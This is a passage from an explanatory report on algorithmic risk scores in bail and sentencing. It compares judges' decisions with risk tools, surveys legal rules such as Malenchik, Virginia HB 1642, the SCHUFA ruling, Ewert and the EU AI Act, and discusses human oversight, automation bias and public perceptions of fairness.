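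Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes by this standard. The other judges may also make mistakes, but their decisions don't prove it. The figure is much lower than the 90 percent in the mid-Atlantic study partly because Rambachan's test is harder to fail. A judge who predicts reasonably well can pass it and still do worse than a tool.

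### Where the tool did worse

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how the Dane County framework would have performed if its recommendations had been followed in every case. The trial did not test this, but the recommendation is known for every case, and its errors can differ from the commissioner's only where the two disagreed.

In the group without printouts, the commissioner ordered a signature bond in 195 cases where the tool recommended cash bail, and set cash bail in 89 cases where the tool recommended a signature bond. The records show how the 195 people behaved on a signature bond, but not how the 89 would have behaved. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail, following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions did, as long as more than 89 of the 195, or 46 percent, stayed out of trouble. It is very likely that they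 did, since police rearrested only about a quarter of all defendants in the interim data.

The full analysis found that the tool alone produced significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, whether the outcome was missed court, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The difference was particularly large for nonwhite defendants. The analysis found no clear difference in how often they made the opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested. The commissioner did better than the tool alone both with and without the printout.

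Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined when the commissioner should see the recommendation, if the aim is to avoid mistakes about new arrests. The best rule they found was to show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was set. This would have prevented only about one mistake in every hundred cases. The results are based on interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial.

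They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and prompted it to choose between cash bail and release. The model was harsher than the commissioner and set unnecessary cash bail more often. The 2024 test used one prompt and a model that is now well out of date, so it is poor evidence of what current models would do.

### Why the studies disagree

| Place | Decision makers | What the study compared | Equally strict? | Result |
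|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 62 judges who saw the tool | Judges' decisions and the local tool alone | Yes | About 90% of judges did worse than the tool |
| New York City (Kleinberg's simulation) | Judges who never saw the model | Judges' decisions and a machine-learning model | Yes, in the result given here | Up to about a quarter less crime under the model |
| Dane County | Possibly one commissioner, with and without the PSA | Commissioner's decisions and the PSA framework alone | No, the framework was stricter | More unnecessary cash bail under the framework |

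The conflict probably arises mostly because the Dane County framework recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner set it. A decision maker who demands cash from more people will nearly always demand it from more people who didn't need it, however well he ranks them by risk. The PSA may have ranked defendants about as well as the commissioner did and still produced worse results because local officials had set the cutoffs too low. Raising the cutoffs until the framework recommended cash only as often as the commissioner set it might have removed much of its disadvantage.

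The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, while the PSA is a national tool that seems to have sorted people poorly in Dane County. The commissioner there also heard from lawyers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly decided from a printed report, so they had fewer chances to learn anything that would justify a departure.

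Finally, if a single commissioner did make all the decisions in the Dane County analysis, the result describes one person's skill. Finding one official who beats the tool would not be surprising, even in a city where nine judges in ten do worse than it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the research comparing human and machine predictions as mixed and hard to interpret. The mid-Atlantic study is still the best evidence on whether departures improve predictions, because it covers many judges who saw the recommendation and it separates worse forecasts from different thresholds.

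### Real discretion and poor decisions

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city clearly exercised real discretion. They rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain, and they considered facts about the defendant that the tool leaves out. But most of them would have had better results if they had kept the same release rates and used the tool's ranking to decide whom to release.

What a court should do about this is less clear. Limiting how often judges may depart would restrain good and bad judges equally, since the two groups departed at about the same rate. The court could let only the best judges depart, but most estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them. Angelova and her co-authors suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble, so that the judges can learn which facts matter. That could help, but it might also make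 judges more afraid to release people.

More accurate predictions also don't settle how many people a court should release. According to the mid-Atlantic study, the city could lower its misconduct rate from 15.9 percent to 14.7 by releasing everyone. But these are rates per released person. Of every 100 defendants, the city now releases about 83, and 13 of them miss court or get arrested. If it released all 100, about 15 would. The city would free 17 more people, and one or two more would miss court or get arrested. Some people would accept that exchange and others would not, even if they agreed on every prediction.

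Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how the same kind of judgment affects the Dane County comparison. The commissioner decides better than the tool if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date after a signature bond. When the outcome is an arrest for a violent crime, the commissioner decides better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the arrest. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. With those values, the data don't show that either the commissioner or the tool is better.

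## Which legal rules try to keep the decision with the judge?

Courts and legislatures have tried several kinds of rules to stop a risk score from deciding a case. Some limit how much weight a judge may give the score. Some let the defendant inspect it. Others require proof that the tool works for people like the defendant, require the judge to explain a departure from the score, or require officials to guard against trusting the tool too much. There is little direct evidence on whether any of these rules changes decisions, so it is more useful to compare what each would let a defendant or an appeal court find out.

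### Limits on relying on a score

Indiana set its limit six years before *Loomis*. Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The county probation department gave him a high-risk score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire on topics including criminal record, work, family and attitudes. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

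In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence. It held that an LSI-R score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and is not meant to determine the total length of a sentence. A judge may use the score to decide how the defendant serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what probation should involve. The court noted that, according to the tool's manual, the tool has no role in "establishing the just penalty".

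A score used to decide how a sentence is served, but not its total length, can still affect how long someone spends in prison. Malenchik was sentenced to six years, with four in prison and two suspended. If the judge had suspended three years because of a lower score, the total would still have been six, but Malenchik would have spent up to a year less in custody.

The case also shows how hard it is to enforce such a limit from a transcript. The trial judge said the risk of recidivism was "quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI" (the latter is a substance abuse screening test), then immediately listed "things that we need to do". The court reporter left out the punctuation, and the supreme court admitted that it couldn't tell whether the judge was citing the tests as evidence of risk or only as a guide to treatment. It affirmed anyway because the judge had given other reasons, including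 that Malenchik had a record and was on probation at the time of the crime.

Indiana judges are also free to ignore a score. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, the same court found no error when a trial judge disregarded a defendant's low LSI-R score, according to the state courts' newsletter Case Clips (2010).

In 2025, Virginia's legislature tried to limit the use of AI tools in criminal justice by statute. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told public radio that it aimed at "preventing over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools" (WVTF, *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). The version that both chambers passed, *HB 1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), barred any decision from pretrial release to parole from being made "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction.

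That wording never became law. The governor's amendments removed the ban on sole reliance, as the side-by-side text in LegiPlex's *Virginia House Bill HB1642 Compare Versions* (2025) shows, although the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), described them as adding "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker". Under the final law, approved on April 2, 2025, nobody may make such a decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law took effect that July, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), though its summary still has the abandoned wording.

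Suppose a judge detains or releases every defendant exactly as a tool recommends, without reading the file. Under the legislature's version, a defendant could argue that the judge had decided solely on the basis of the tool. Under the final version, a human was involved, so the defendant would have to rely on another sentence in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), which requires the judicial officer to make the decision, and argue that approving a result is not the same as making a decision. That argument might succeed, but the dropped wording would have made the defendant's case easier.

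The statute's broad definition of a tool includes any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates predictions or recommendations. This plausibly covers simple point systems like Virginia's sentencing worksheet. The statute also preserves a defendant's right to raise any objection the law already permits, though it doesn't create a new one.

### When the score itself counts as the decision

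European data protection law contains a ban like the one Virginia dropped. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If this rule is read narrowly, a company that produces a score could avoid it by leaving the formal decision to someone else.

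The European Union's highest court rejected that reading in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

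In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Software at the credit agency SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a bank would refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

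The judges were worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. If the score itself counts as the decision, SCHUFA may produce such scores only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as a national law with proper safeguards, and must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

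A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies treating a credit score as a decision as the least secure step in the SCHUFA ruling. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automatic or that Article 22 of the GDPR can cover credit refusals. But to treat the score itself as a decision, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. If lenders examined each application more closely, the same score might not count as a decision.

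The judgment has no legal force in Wisconsin. Even in Europe, the GDPR doesn't directly govern how criminal courts handle criminal cases, which falls under a separate directive with a similar ban. But the test is still worth applying to *Loomis* as an exercise, because in both cases a company kept its weights secret, the official who used the score didn't know them, and the person scored couldn't get them from the company or the official.

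Two of the three conditions seem to be met. A corrections agent filled in the COMPAS assessment, but a formula turned the answers into scores, and the choice between probation and prison is significant. It is less clear whether Judge Horne drew strongly on the scores. He cited them when he refused probation, but he also cited the crime and Loomis's record. Nothing in the case showed that Wisconsin judges sent people with high scores to prison "in almost all cases".

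Under the European test, Loomis would probably still have lost on that evidence, but he would have known what evidence to look for. That test depends on how decision makers normally treat a score, which court records can help to show, while Wisconsin's "not determinative" test depends on what influenced one judge in one case. If Loomis had won under the European test, he would have been entitled to an explanation of the scoring, which is much of what he wanted.

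The test better fits Dane County, another American example, where staff usually took the supervision level straight from the decision-making framework. A European court might well conclude that the framework had determined the level, even though a commissioner had signed the order.

### Letting the defendant see the score

Kansas law is unusual in letting a risk score from the LSI-R limit the judge's options. A court may assign someone on probation to community corrections, instead of supervision by the court's own officers, only if the tool rates that person at moderate risk or higher. The judge still chooses between the two for anyone who meets that threshold.

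John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and faced probation. He scored as high risk on the LSI-R, a risk assessment. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked to see the completed assessment but received only the cover page, which gave scores under general headings. The trial judge refused to release the rest, reasoning that the law gave the defense access to "diagnostic reports" and that only a medical provider could make a diagnosis. He then assigned Walls to community corrections.

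In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals threw out the sentence. It held that state law entitled the defense to the whole assessment, including the questions, the answers and the points for each item. It also held that withholding the assessment violated due process, because the judge had to rely on the LSI-R to impose that kind of supervision. Indiana had required less disclosure in *Malenchik*. When the defendant complained that his lawyer had not received the scoring sheets before the hearing, the court replied that he could see the results in the presentence report and dispute them.

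The difference matters because a cover page omits the judgments behind a score. Virginia's pretrial officers, for instance, disagreed about how much work counts as employment. A defendant who sees only a total for "employment" can't know that he lost points over a definition. Seeing the answer and its points would let him dispute both.

*Walls* is unpublished, though, so it carries less weight as precedent. The court also excluded proprietary material from its ruling, since Walls had not requested any, so it did not decide whether a company can keep a formula secret.

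Idaho decided that question for pretrial tools only. Under Idaho Code (2026), section 19-1910, the information used to build and validate a tool must be open to public inspection and testing. When a court has considered a score, the parties may review every calculation and all the data behind it. The tool's builders and users may not invoke trade secrets to block discovery of records of how it was built and validated. According to LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019), the governor signed the law in March 2019 and it took effect that July.

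If a rule like Idaho's had applied at Loomis's sentencing, he could have traced how each answer affected his scores. The state or the company would have had to disclose the formula or stop using the tool. But the rule doesn't directly stop a judge from following the score without thinking. It gives the defense lawyer material for an argument, and whether that argument gets any attention depends on the judge and how long the hearing lasts. The individual points in New York City's release tool are already public, and judges there still seem to count the same missed court dates and convictions twice.

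### Proof that the tool works for the person scored

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would have required the state or local government to formally validate a tool as "free of bias" before using it, and to publish the report. The bill's sponsor describes this requirement in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, but the law that passed does not include it.

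A requirement to prove "no bias" would have been hard to satisfy because, as the dispute over COMPAS shows, an imperfect tool generally can't be fair by every measure. A legislature that demands such proof has to specify which kind of bias it means.

The Supreme Court of Canada set a more workable rule in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess risk, including the risk that inmates would reoffend. He argued that nobody had shown the tools were accurate for Indigenous people. The court ruled in his favor by seven votes to two, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018) explains. It found that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its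 information about inmates accurate.

The ruling required the prison service to find out whether the tools were wrong about Indigenous inmates, but did not establish that they were. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2018), the authorities must show that the tools are effective for the people they assess. Wisconsin took nearly the opposite approach. It allowed COMPAS scores into court before the state had finished a local validation study, and required a written caution telling the judge that the study was unfinished. A judge can do very little with that caution at a sentencing hearing, but a prison service or corrections department can commission such a study.

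*Ewert* is about prison officials, not judges. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* lists security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences among the matters the scores can affect. The reasoning in *Ewert* also rests on a specific statute, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a score at a bail hearing. Still, Canadian criminal courts have taken notice of the litigation. A later judgment, *R v Natomagan*, cites the Federal Court of Canada's earlier decision in the case, *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), for the point that a risk score sticks to an offender "like a branding".

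Approval by a central body is a weaker form of the same idea. In *In Re* (2024), the Idaho Supreme Court ordered that from January 2025 the state's courts may consider only approved pretrial tools. It found that the PSA and the Virginia pretrial instrument had been "validated nationally". National validation alone may not be enough, since a tool that had performed acceptably elsewhere seems to have sorted people poorly in Dane County. Validation also doesn't determine what a judge should do with one defendant. A tool can be equally accurate for every group and still be only slightly better than a guess, as Virginia's sentencing score nearly was.

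### Explaining a departure

New Jersey regulates the judge's reasoning more directly than Indiana, where judges may disregard a score. New Jersey's bail reform law requires a judge to consider the risk assessment and the recommendation, along with anything the prosecutor or defendant provides. A 2018 opinion published by New Jersey Courts states that recommendations "do not replace judicial discretion", but that a judge who does not follow one must explain why.

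Requiring judges to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. A judge who agrees can just sign the order, while one who disagrees has to write an explanation that a prosecutor, defense lawyer or appeal court may attack. If she finds the case evenly balanced and has 20 more to hear that morning, the extra work could lead her to follow the recommendation. The rule would then increase agreement without changing anyone's view of the defendant, and the effect would be largest in close cases, where her judgment matters most.

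New Jersey's law is not as lopsided as this description suggests, because another section requires written findings and reasons in every detention order. That section is in the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023). Together the two duties work like this:

| Recommendation | Judge's order | Does the judge have to explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release on certain conditions | Release on those conditions | No |
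| Release on certain conditions | Release on stricter or lighter conditions | Yes, as a departure |
| Release on certain conditions | Detention | Yes, as a detention order |
| Against release | Release | Yes, as a departure |
| Against release | Detention | Yes, as a detention order |

The easiest option for a judge is to release someone on exactly the recommended conditions. This benefits a defendant who would otherwise have stayed in jail, but it also means that a defendant can be put on electronic monitoring because the grid calls for it, without anyone having to explain why he needs it.

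A judge who follows a recommendation to detain someone must give reasons, but the recommendation can supply part of them. The court rule quoted in the 2018 opinion allowed judges to treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release. One order from the New Jersey Appellate Division is a checklist with printed lines for the recommendation, the PSA scores and the violence flag. A mark on one of these lines shows that someone noted the score, but not how much it affected the decision.

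Requiring judges to explain departures from a recommendation doesn't force them to follow it. Kentucky's 2011 law required a reason for departing, yet most judges departed from its recommendation more often than they followed it. Judges in New Jersey also had to explain departures, and they still departed often in some detention hearings. But both states changed other rules at the same time, so the figures can't show how many more departures there would have been without this requirement.

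Making departures harder is also defensible. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, most judges did worse than the tool would have. If most departures are mistakes, a rule that discourages some of them could help, but it would discourage useful ones too, and a judge can justify a bad departure in writing as easily as a good one. Written reasons would be more useful if courts compared them with what defendants later did.

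A court that wanted explanations without encouraging judges to agree with the score could require a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample that includes decisions that follow the score. Bail courts don't have time to explain every decision, but explaining a sample would take little time. Because judges wouldn't know in advance which decisions they had to explain, they couldn't reliably avoid the work by agreeing with the score.

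### A duty to guard against automation bias

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the only law of this group that explicitly mentions the problem of people trusting machines too readily. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to particular facts. A score that a judge consults at sentencing plausibly fits this description, although the Act does not mention bail or sentencing scores by name. The high-risk list also includes law enforcement authorities' use of AI to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The Act defines those authorities to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a probation service that scores offenders could also be covered.

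Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

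A separate provision bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" weakens this ban, as it does other rules. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a person's involvement in a crime.

It is unclear whether the Act would cover a tool as simple as the PSA. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer how to produce its outputs, and software that only follows rules written by people is excluded. The PSA's points seem to come from a statistical analysis, but a court that uses it only adds them up. It would be much harder to argue that the PSA falls outside Virginia's statute, which refers to any "algorithm".

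The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed those for listed uses, including the ones in justice, to December 2, 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law has taken effect. No one therefore knows from experience how a court would show that its judges are alert to automation bias. Training certificates would be the easiest evidence to provide, but they would show only that the judges had been told about the problem.

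### A missing judge, a missing reason and an uncritical judge

| Rule | Could it expose a decision no judge made? | Could it expose a missing reason? | Could it expose uncritical approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (Virginia) | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on a score's weight (Indiana, Wisconsin) | Yes | Yes, if no other reason supports the sentence | Rarely, because the judge can cite the record |
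| SCHUFA test | Yes | No | Partly, from how decision makers usually act |
| Disclosure (Kansas, Idaho) | No | No | Sometimes, if the judge ignores a proven error |
| Proof of validity (Canada) | No | No | No |
| Reasons for departing (New Jersey) | No | Yes, for departures | No |
| Oversight duties (EU AI Act) | Yes | No | Uncertain until courts apply them |

Most of these rules are best at catching decisions made without a human, which are the least common failure. In American courts a judge or commissioner nearly always signs the order, so a rule that requires a human to take part will seldom be violated. The SCHUFA test comes closest to detecting uncritical approval because it depends on how closely decisions usually follow the scores, not only on who signs.

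Even that test could single out the wrong court. A reviewing court that checked how often decision makers follow the score would be more suspicious of Dane County than of Utah, although the randomized trials found that seeing the PSA raised agreement with it about equally in both places. None of these laws requires a court to run such a trial.

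## Does the judge's signature make the decision accountable and acceptable?

People see an algorithm that decides cases alone as less fair than a human judge. In experiments from 2026, that difference disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was brief. A judge's signature can evidently make a decision acceptable with little effort from the judge, but that acceptance doesn't mean the judge controlled the decision or that anyone has to answer for it.

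### Control, answerability and acceptance

A judge has control over a case if the outcome depends on the judge's own assessment. Answerability means that somebody must explain the outcome and can face correction or consequences if it is wrong. Acceptance means that defendants and the public regard the decision as fair. Acceptance has practical value, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, according to legal psychology research cited in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022).

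Control over a decision, accountability for it and public acceptance of it can each exist without the others. A Virginia judge who ignores a recommendation for diversion controls the sentence but doesn't have to explain that choice. In Dane County, a commissioner who ordered supervision was formally answerable for the supervision level, though staff took it straight from the framework. People may accept a ruling because a judge signed it, without knowing how the judge reached it.

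### The argument that oversight protects the tool

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can catch a tool's mistakes, and that most research suggests they can't. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do reject it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Catching mistakes is also difficult because agencies usually adopt a tool for predicting better than the staff who are then asked to check it.

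If Green is right, human oversight fails to correct the tool's errors and also makes a flawed tool easier to defend. Legislators and courts that would never let such a tool decide alone accept it because a person can overrule it. His main example is *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy of COMPAS and its effect on due process, and answered them by pointing to the judge's discretion. Green finds this reasoning circular because the court wanted scores to improve sentencing but upheld this sentence on the ground that the score had not affected it.

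Green also thinks oversight policies shift responsibility to the people with the least power over the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. The investigators had done a poor job, but the chief and the companies had given them an unreliable system. Officials would be doing the same in a bail court if they wrote a harsh decision-making framework and then pointed out that judges were free to depart from it.

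Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. His examples are self-driving cars, content moderation on Facebook, and border searches, where a European guard has an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveler. Legal protections against automated decisions often stop applying once a person takes part, so an organization can avoid them by employing someone to approve the system's results.

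That person may then take the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019) developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* from accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility, which protects the technology.

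Together, these arguments are a serious objection to relying on the judge's signature for accountability. If they are right, a hurried judge approves what the tool recommends, and that approval satisfies the law. Officials then cite it whenever critics attack the tool. If the decision turns out badly, the judge takes the blame and nobody fixes the tool.

### How well the charge fits courts

Most of these steps are empirical claims, and some fit courts poorly. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, as Green himself acknowledges, though he writes that they do so "typically in detrimental ways". So for courts, his argument has to be that judges fail to correct the tool's errors even when they use their own judgment.

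The evidence on whether court officials decide better than risk tools is mixed. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the local tool would have done, while the Dane County commissioner set less unnecessary cash bail than the framework would have. Both results were published after Green's article.

The mid-Atlantic result supports Green's claim that people override tools badly, but it also suggests that the judges' own predictions did more harm than the tool's. Someone could use it to argue that judges should follow the tool more often. Green would presumably answer that accuracy isn't the only concern, since a tool can predict fairly well and still leave out factors the law requires a judge to consider.

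His evidence on this last point is more troubling for courts. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Virginia's sentencing figures are consistent with this, because judges there became harsher toward young defendants, relative to older ones, after courts began using the tool. A judge could depart from half of the tool's recommendations and still give risk more weight than before.

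Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognizing quasi-automation. There is little evidence from courts on two of them: the support the person receives and how far the person must adapt to the system. Results on the other five are mixed.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | What courts look like |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Very little time for each case | Often fits: first appearances took three to seven minutes in Dane County |
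| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | Mixed: judges know the law, but even the *Loomis* justices struggled to understand COMPAS |
| Liability | The person is there to take responsibility for failures | Partly fits: elected judges can lose their seats over a bad release |
| Information | The person can't see all the relevant facts | Often fits: Utah judges had only an online file, and the weights in COMPAS are secret |
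| Agency | The person can't change the result, or rarely does | Mostly doesn't fit: Utah judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of cases |

Judges in these courts can and often do disagree with a recommendation, but they may lack both the time and the information to do so well. The term "quasi-automation" fits supervision levels in Dane County better than cash bail, where it is wrong for most of their decisions.

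### Who takes the blame?

In Elish's account, the person shields the technology from blame. This is almost the reverse of the Kentucky account, in which the recommendation gives the judge cover. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe something close to the Kentucky account as "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility and avoid accounting for bad results.

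Both could happen in the same courthouse, depending on whether the judge rejected the recommendation or followed it.

Neither account covers unnecessary jailing in much detail. Elish studied accidents, which cause visible damage and lead to an investigation, while an unnecessary detention usually does neither. Courts may therefore have a bigger problem with nobody being blamed for unnecessary detentions than with the wrong person being blamed.

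Most experiments on blame concern technologies other than risk scores. Awad and colleagues (2020), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people blame drivers more than automated cars when both make mistakes, which fits Elish's account. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) studied how people assign moral responsibility in bail decisions made with AI assistance. To test Elish's account against the cover theory, researchers would have to vary whether a judge followed or rejected a score, keep the bad result the same, and ask people who was at fault. There seems to be no such experiment on judges.

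### What a judge can do that a score can't

The first argument for having a judge decide is that the defendant gets a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the affected person can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favor. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that this respects people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If a judge decides, the defendant can argue about what the score leaves out, which isn't possible with the score alone.

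Even a five-minute hearing has some value, since a lawyer needs only a few seconds to say that a client starts a new job on Monday. But judges in Utah and Kentucky made their first release decisions without a hearing. Their signatures on those orders didn't mean that anyone had heard the defendant, though a later hearing might remedy that.

Judges can also give reasons that a defendant can use to contest the decision, but the rules in New Jersey and Wisconsin leave large gaps in the duty to give them.

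Appeal courts are a weaker check than the right to appeal suggests. In *Malenchik* and *Samsa*, they deferred to trial judges whose use or understanding of the scores was in doubt, and such deference protects careless decisions as well as careful ones. Appeals work better against more obvious errors, such as the withheld assessment in *Walls*. They are also less useful in bail cases, because someone held for only a few weeks may be out before an appeal court rules.

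Voters can remove elected judges, but this holds judges accountable mainly for bad releases, because voters are much less likely to notice a needless detention.

The last argument is that a judge can refuse. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* calls this conscience, the capacity to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable and to say, "I cannot do this." The article acknowledges that conscience rarely enters most cases. But the rare cases can matter a great deal to the people in them. If the courts had applied their tools automatically, Judge Garcia could not have been lenient toward a 62-year-old with a high score, and the Virginia judges could not have been lenient toward young defendants.

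This seems to be the best reason to keep a judge, and it holds even if judges predict worse than the tool. But judges may not use the power evenly. The Virginia judges who showed mercy to young defendants also gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. A judge also has to notice that a case is unusual before refusing the result. That requires reading the file or listening to the lawyers, and a judge can sign the order without doing either.

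Green's own proposal shifts much of the accountability from the judge to the agency that adopts the tool. Before adopting it, the agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. This would hold accountable the officials who set a framework's cutoffs, who now rarely have to defend them. But a man whose record lists somebody else's conviction would still need a judge who can correct the mistake at the hearing.

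### How people rate human and algorithmic judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on Americans recruited online. Each person read one story about a man who lost his case. In the first experiment, he wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how each factor had affected the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

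| Change in the story | First experiment (1,710 people) | Second experiment (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 points | −0.58 points |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 points | +0.29 points |
| People can trace how the decision came about | +0.31 points | +0.30 points |

All of these effects are statistically significant. The gap between human and algorithm in the bail experiment is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported standard errors. That is noticeable, but small enough that many people rated the algorithm higher than others rated the human judge. In the first experiment, the gap was about the same size for a camera refund as for a prison sentence.

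A hearing raised ratings of the algorithm about as much as ratings of the human judge, even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In the bail experiment, a hearing and a traceable decision together added about 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human judge and the algorithm, so people rated an algorithm with both roughly as highly as a human judge with neither. The Utah judges decided without a hearing, so by this measure their advantage over a machine may be small.

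"Traceable" in these stories meant that the decision maker had used a simple flowchart, so anyone could work out how a different fact would have changed the result. The experiments did not test whether receiving a judge's written reasons helps. The finding is still relevant to the choice of tool, because the PSA's points are public and the COMPAS weights are not. But making a tool easier to understand may improve acceptance without improving control. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more.

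In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues estimated why people thought the algorithm less fair. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and about whether John had a chance to make his arguments for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, people prefer a human judge largely because they expect better decisions, even though the stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate. That expectation would have been wrong for most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, at least when predicting who would get into trouble if released.

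### Judges who take an algorithm's advice

In these stories the algorithm or the human decided alone, which is not how American courts use risk scores. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps final authority. They ran two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, again on bail, sentencing and arbitration. Overall, adding the judge eliminated the fairness gap.

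The researchers also had some participants read about a thorough review by the judge and others about a brief one, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar announcement for the study. The brief review closed the gap completely. The 2026 paper warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Green predicted something similar, though he was writing about governments and courts, and the experiments are about the public.

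The judge's involvement closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a human judge reassures people less if they have less reason to trust human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports a related finding by Kim and Peng (2024) that Americans preferred human judges overall but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

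Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as those made by a human alone, and decisions made by an AI alone as less fair. Their online experiment had 264 participants, or 88 per group if split evenly, so it could easily have missed a real difference between human and combined decisions as large as the bail gap in the 2022 experiments.

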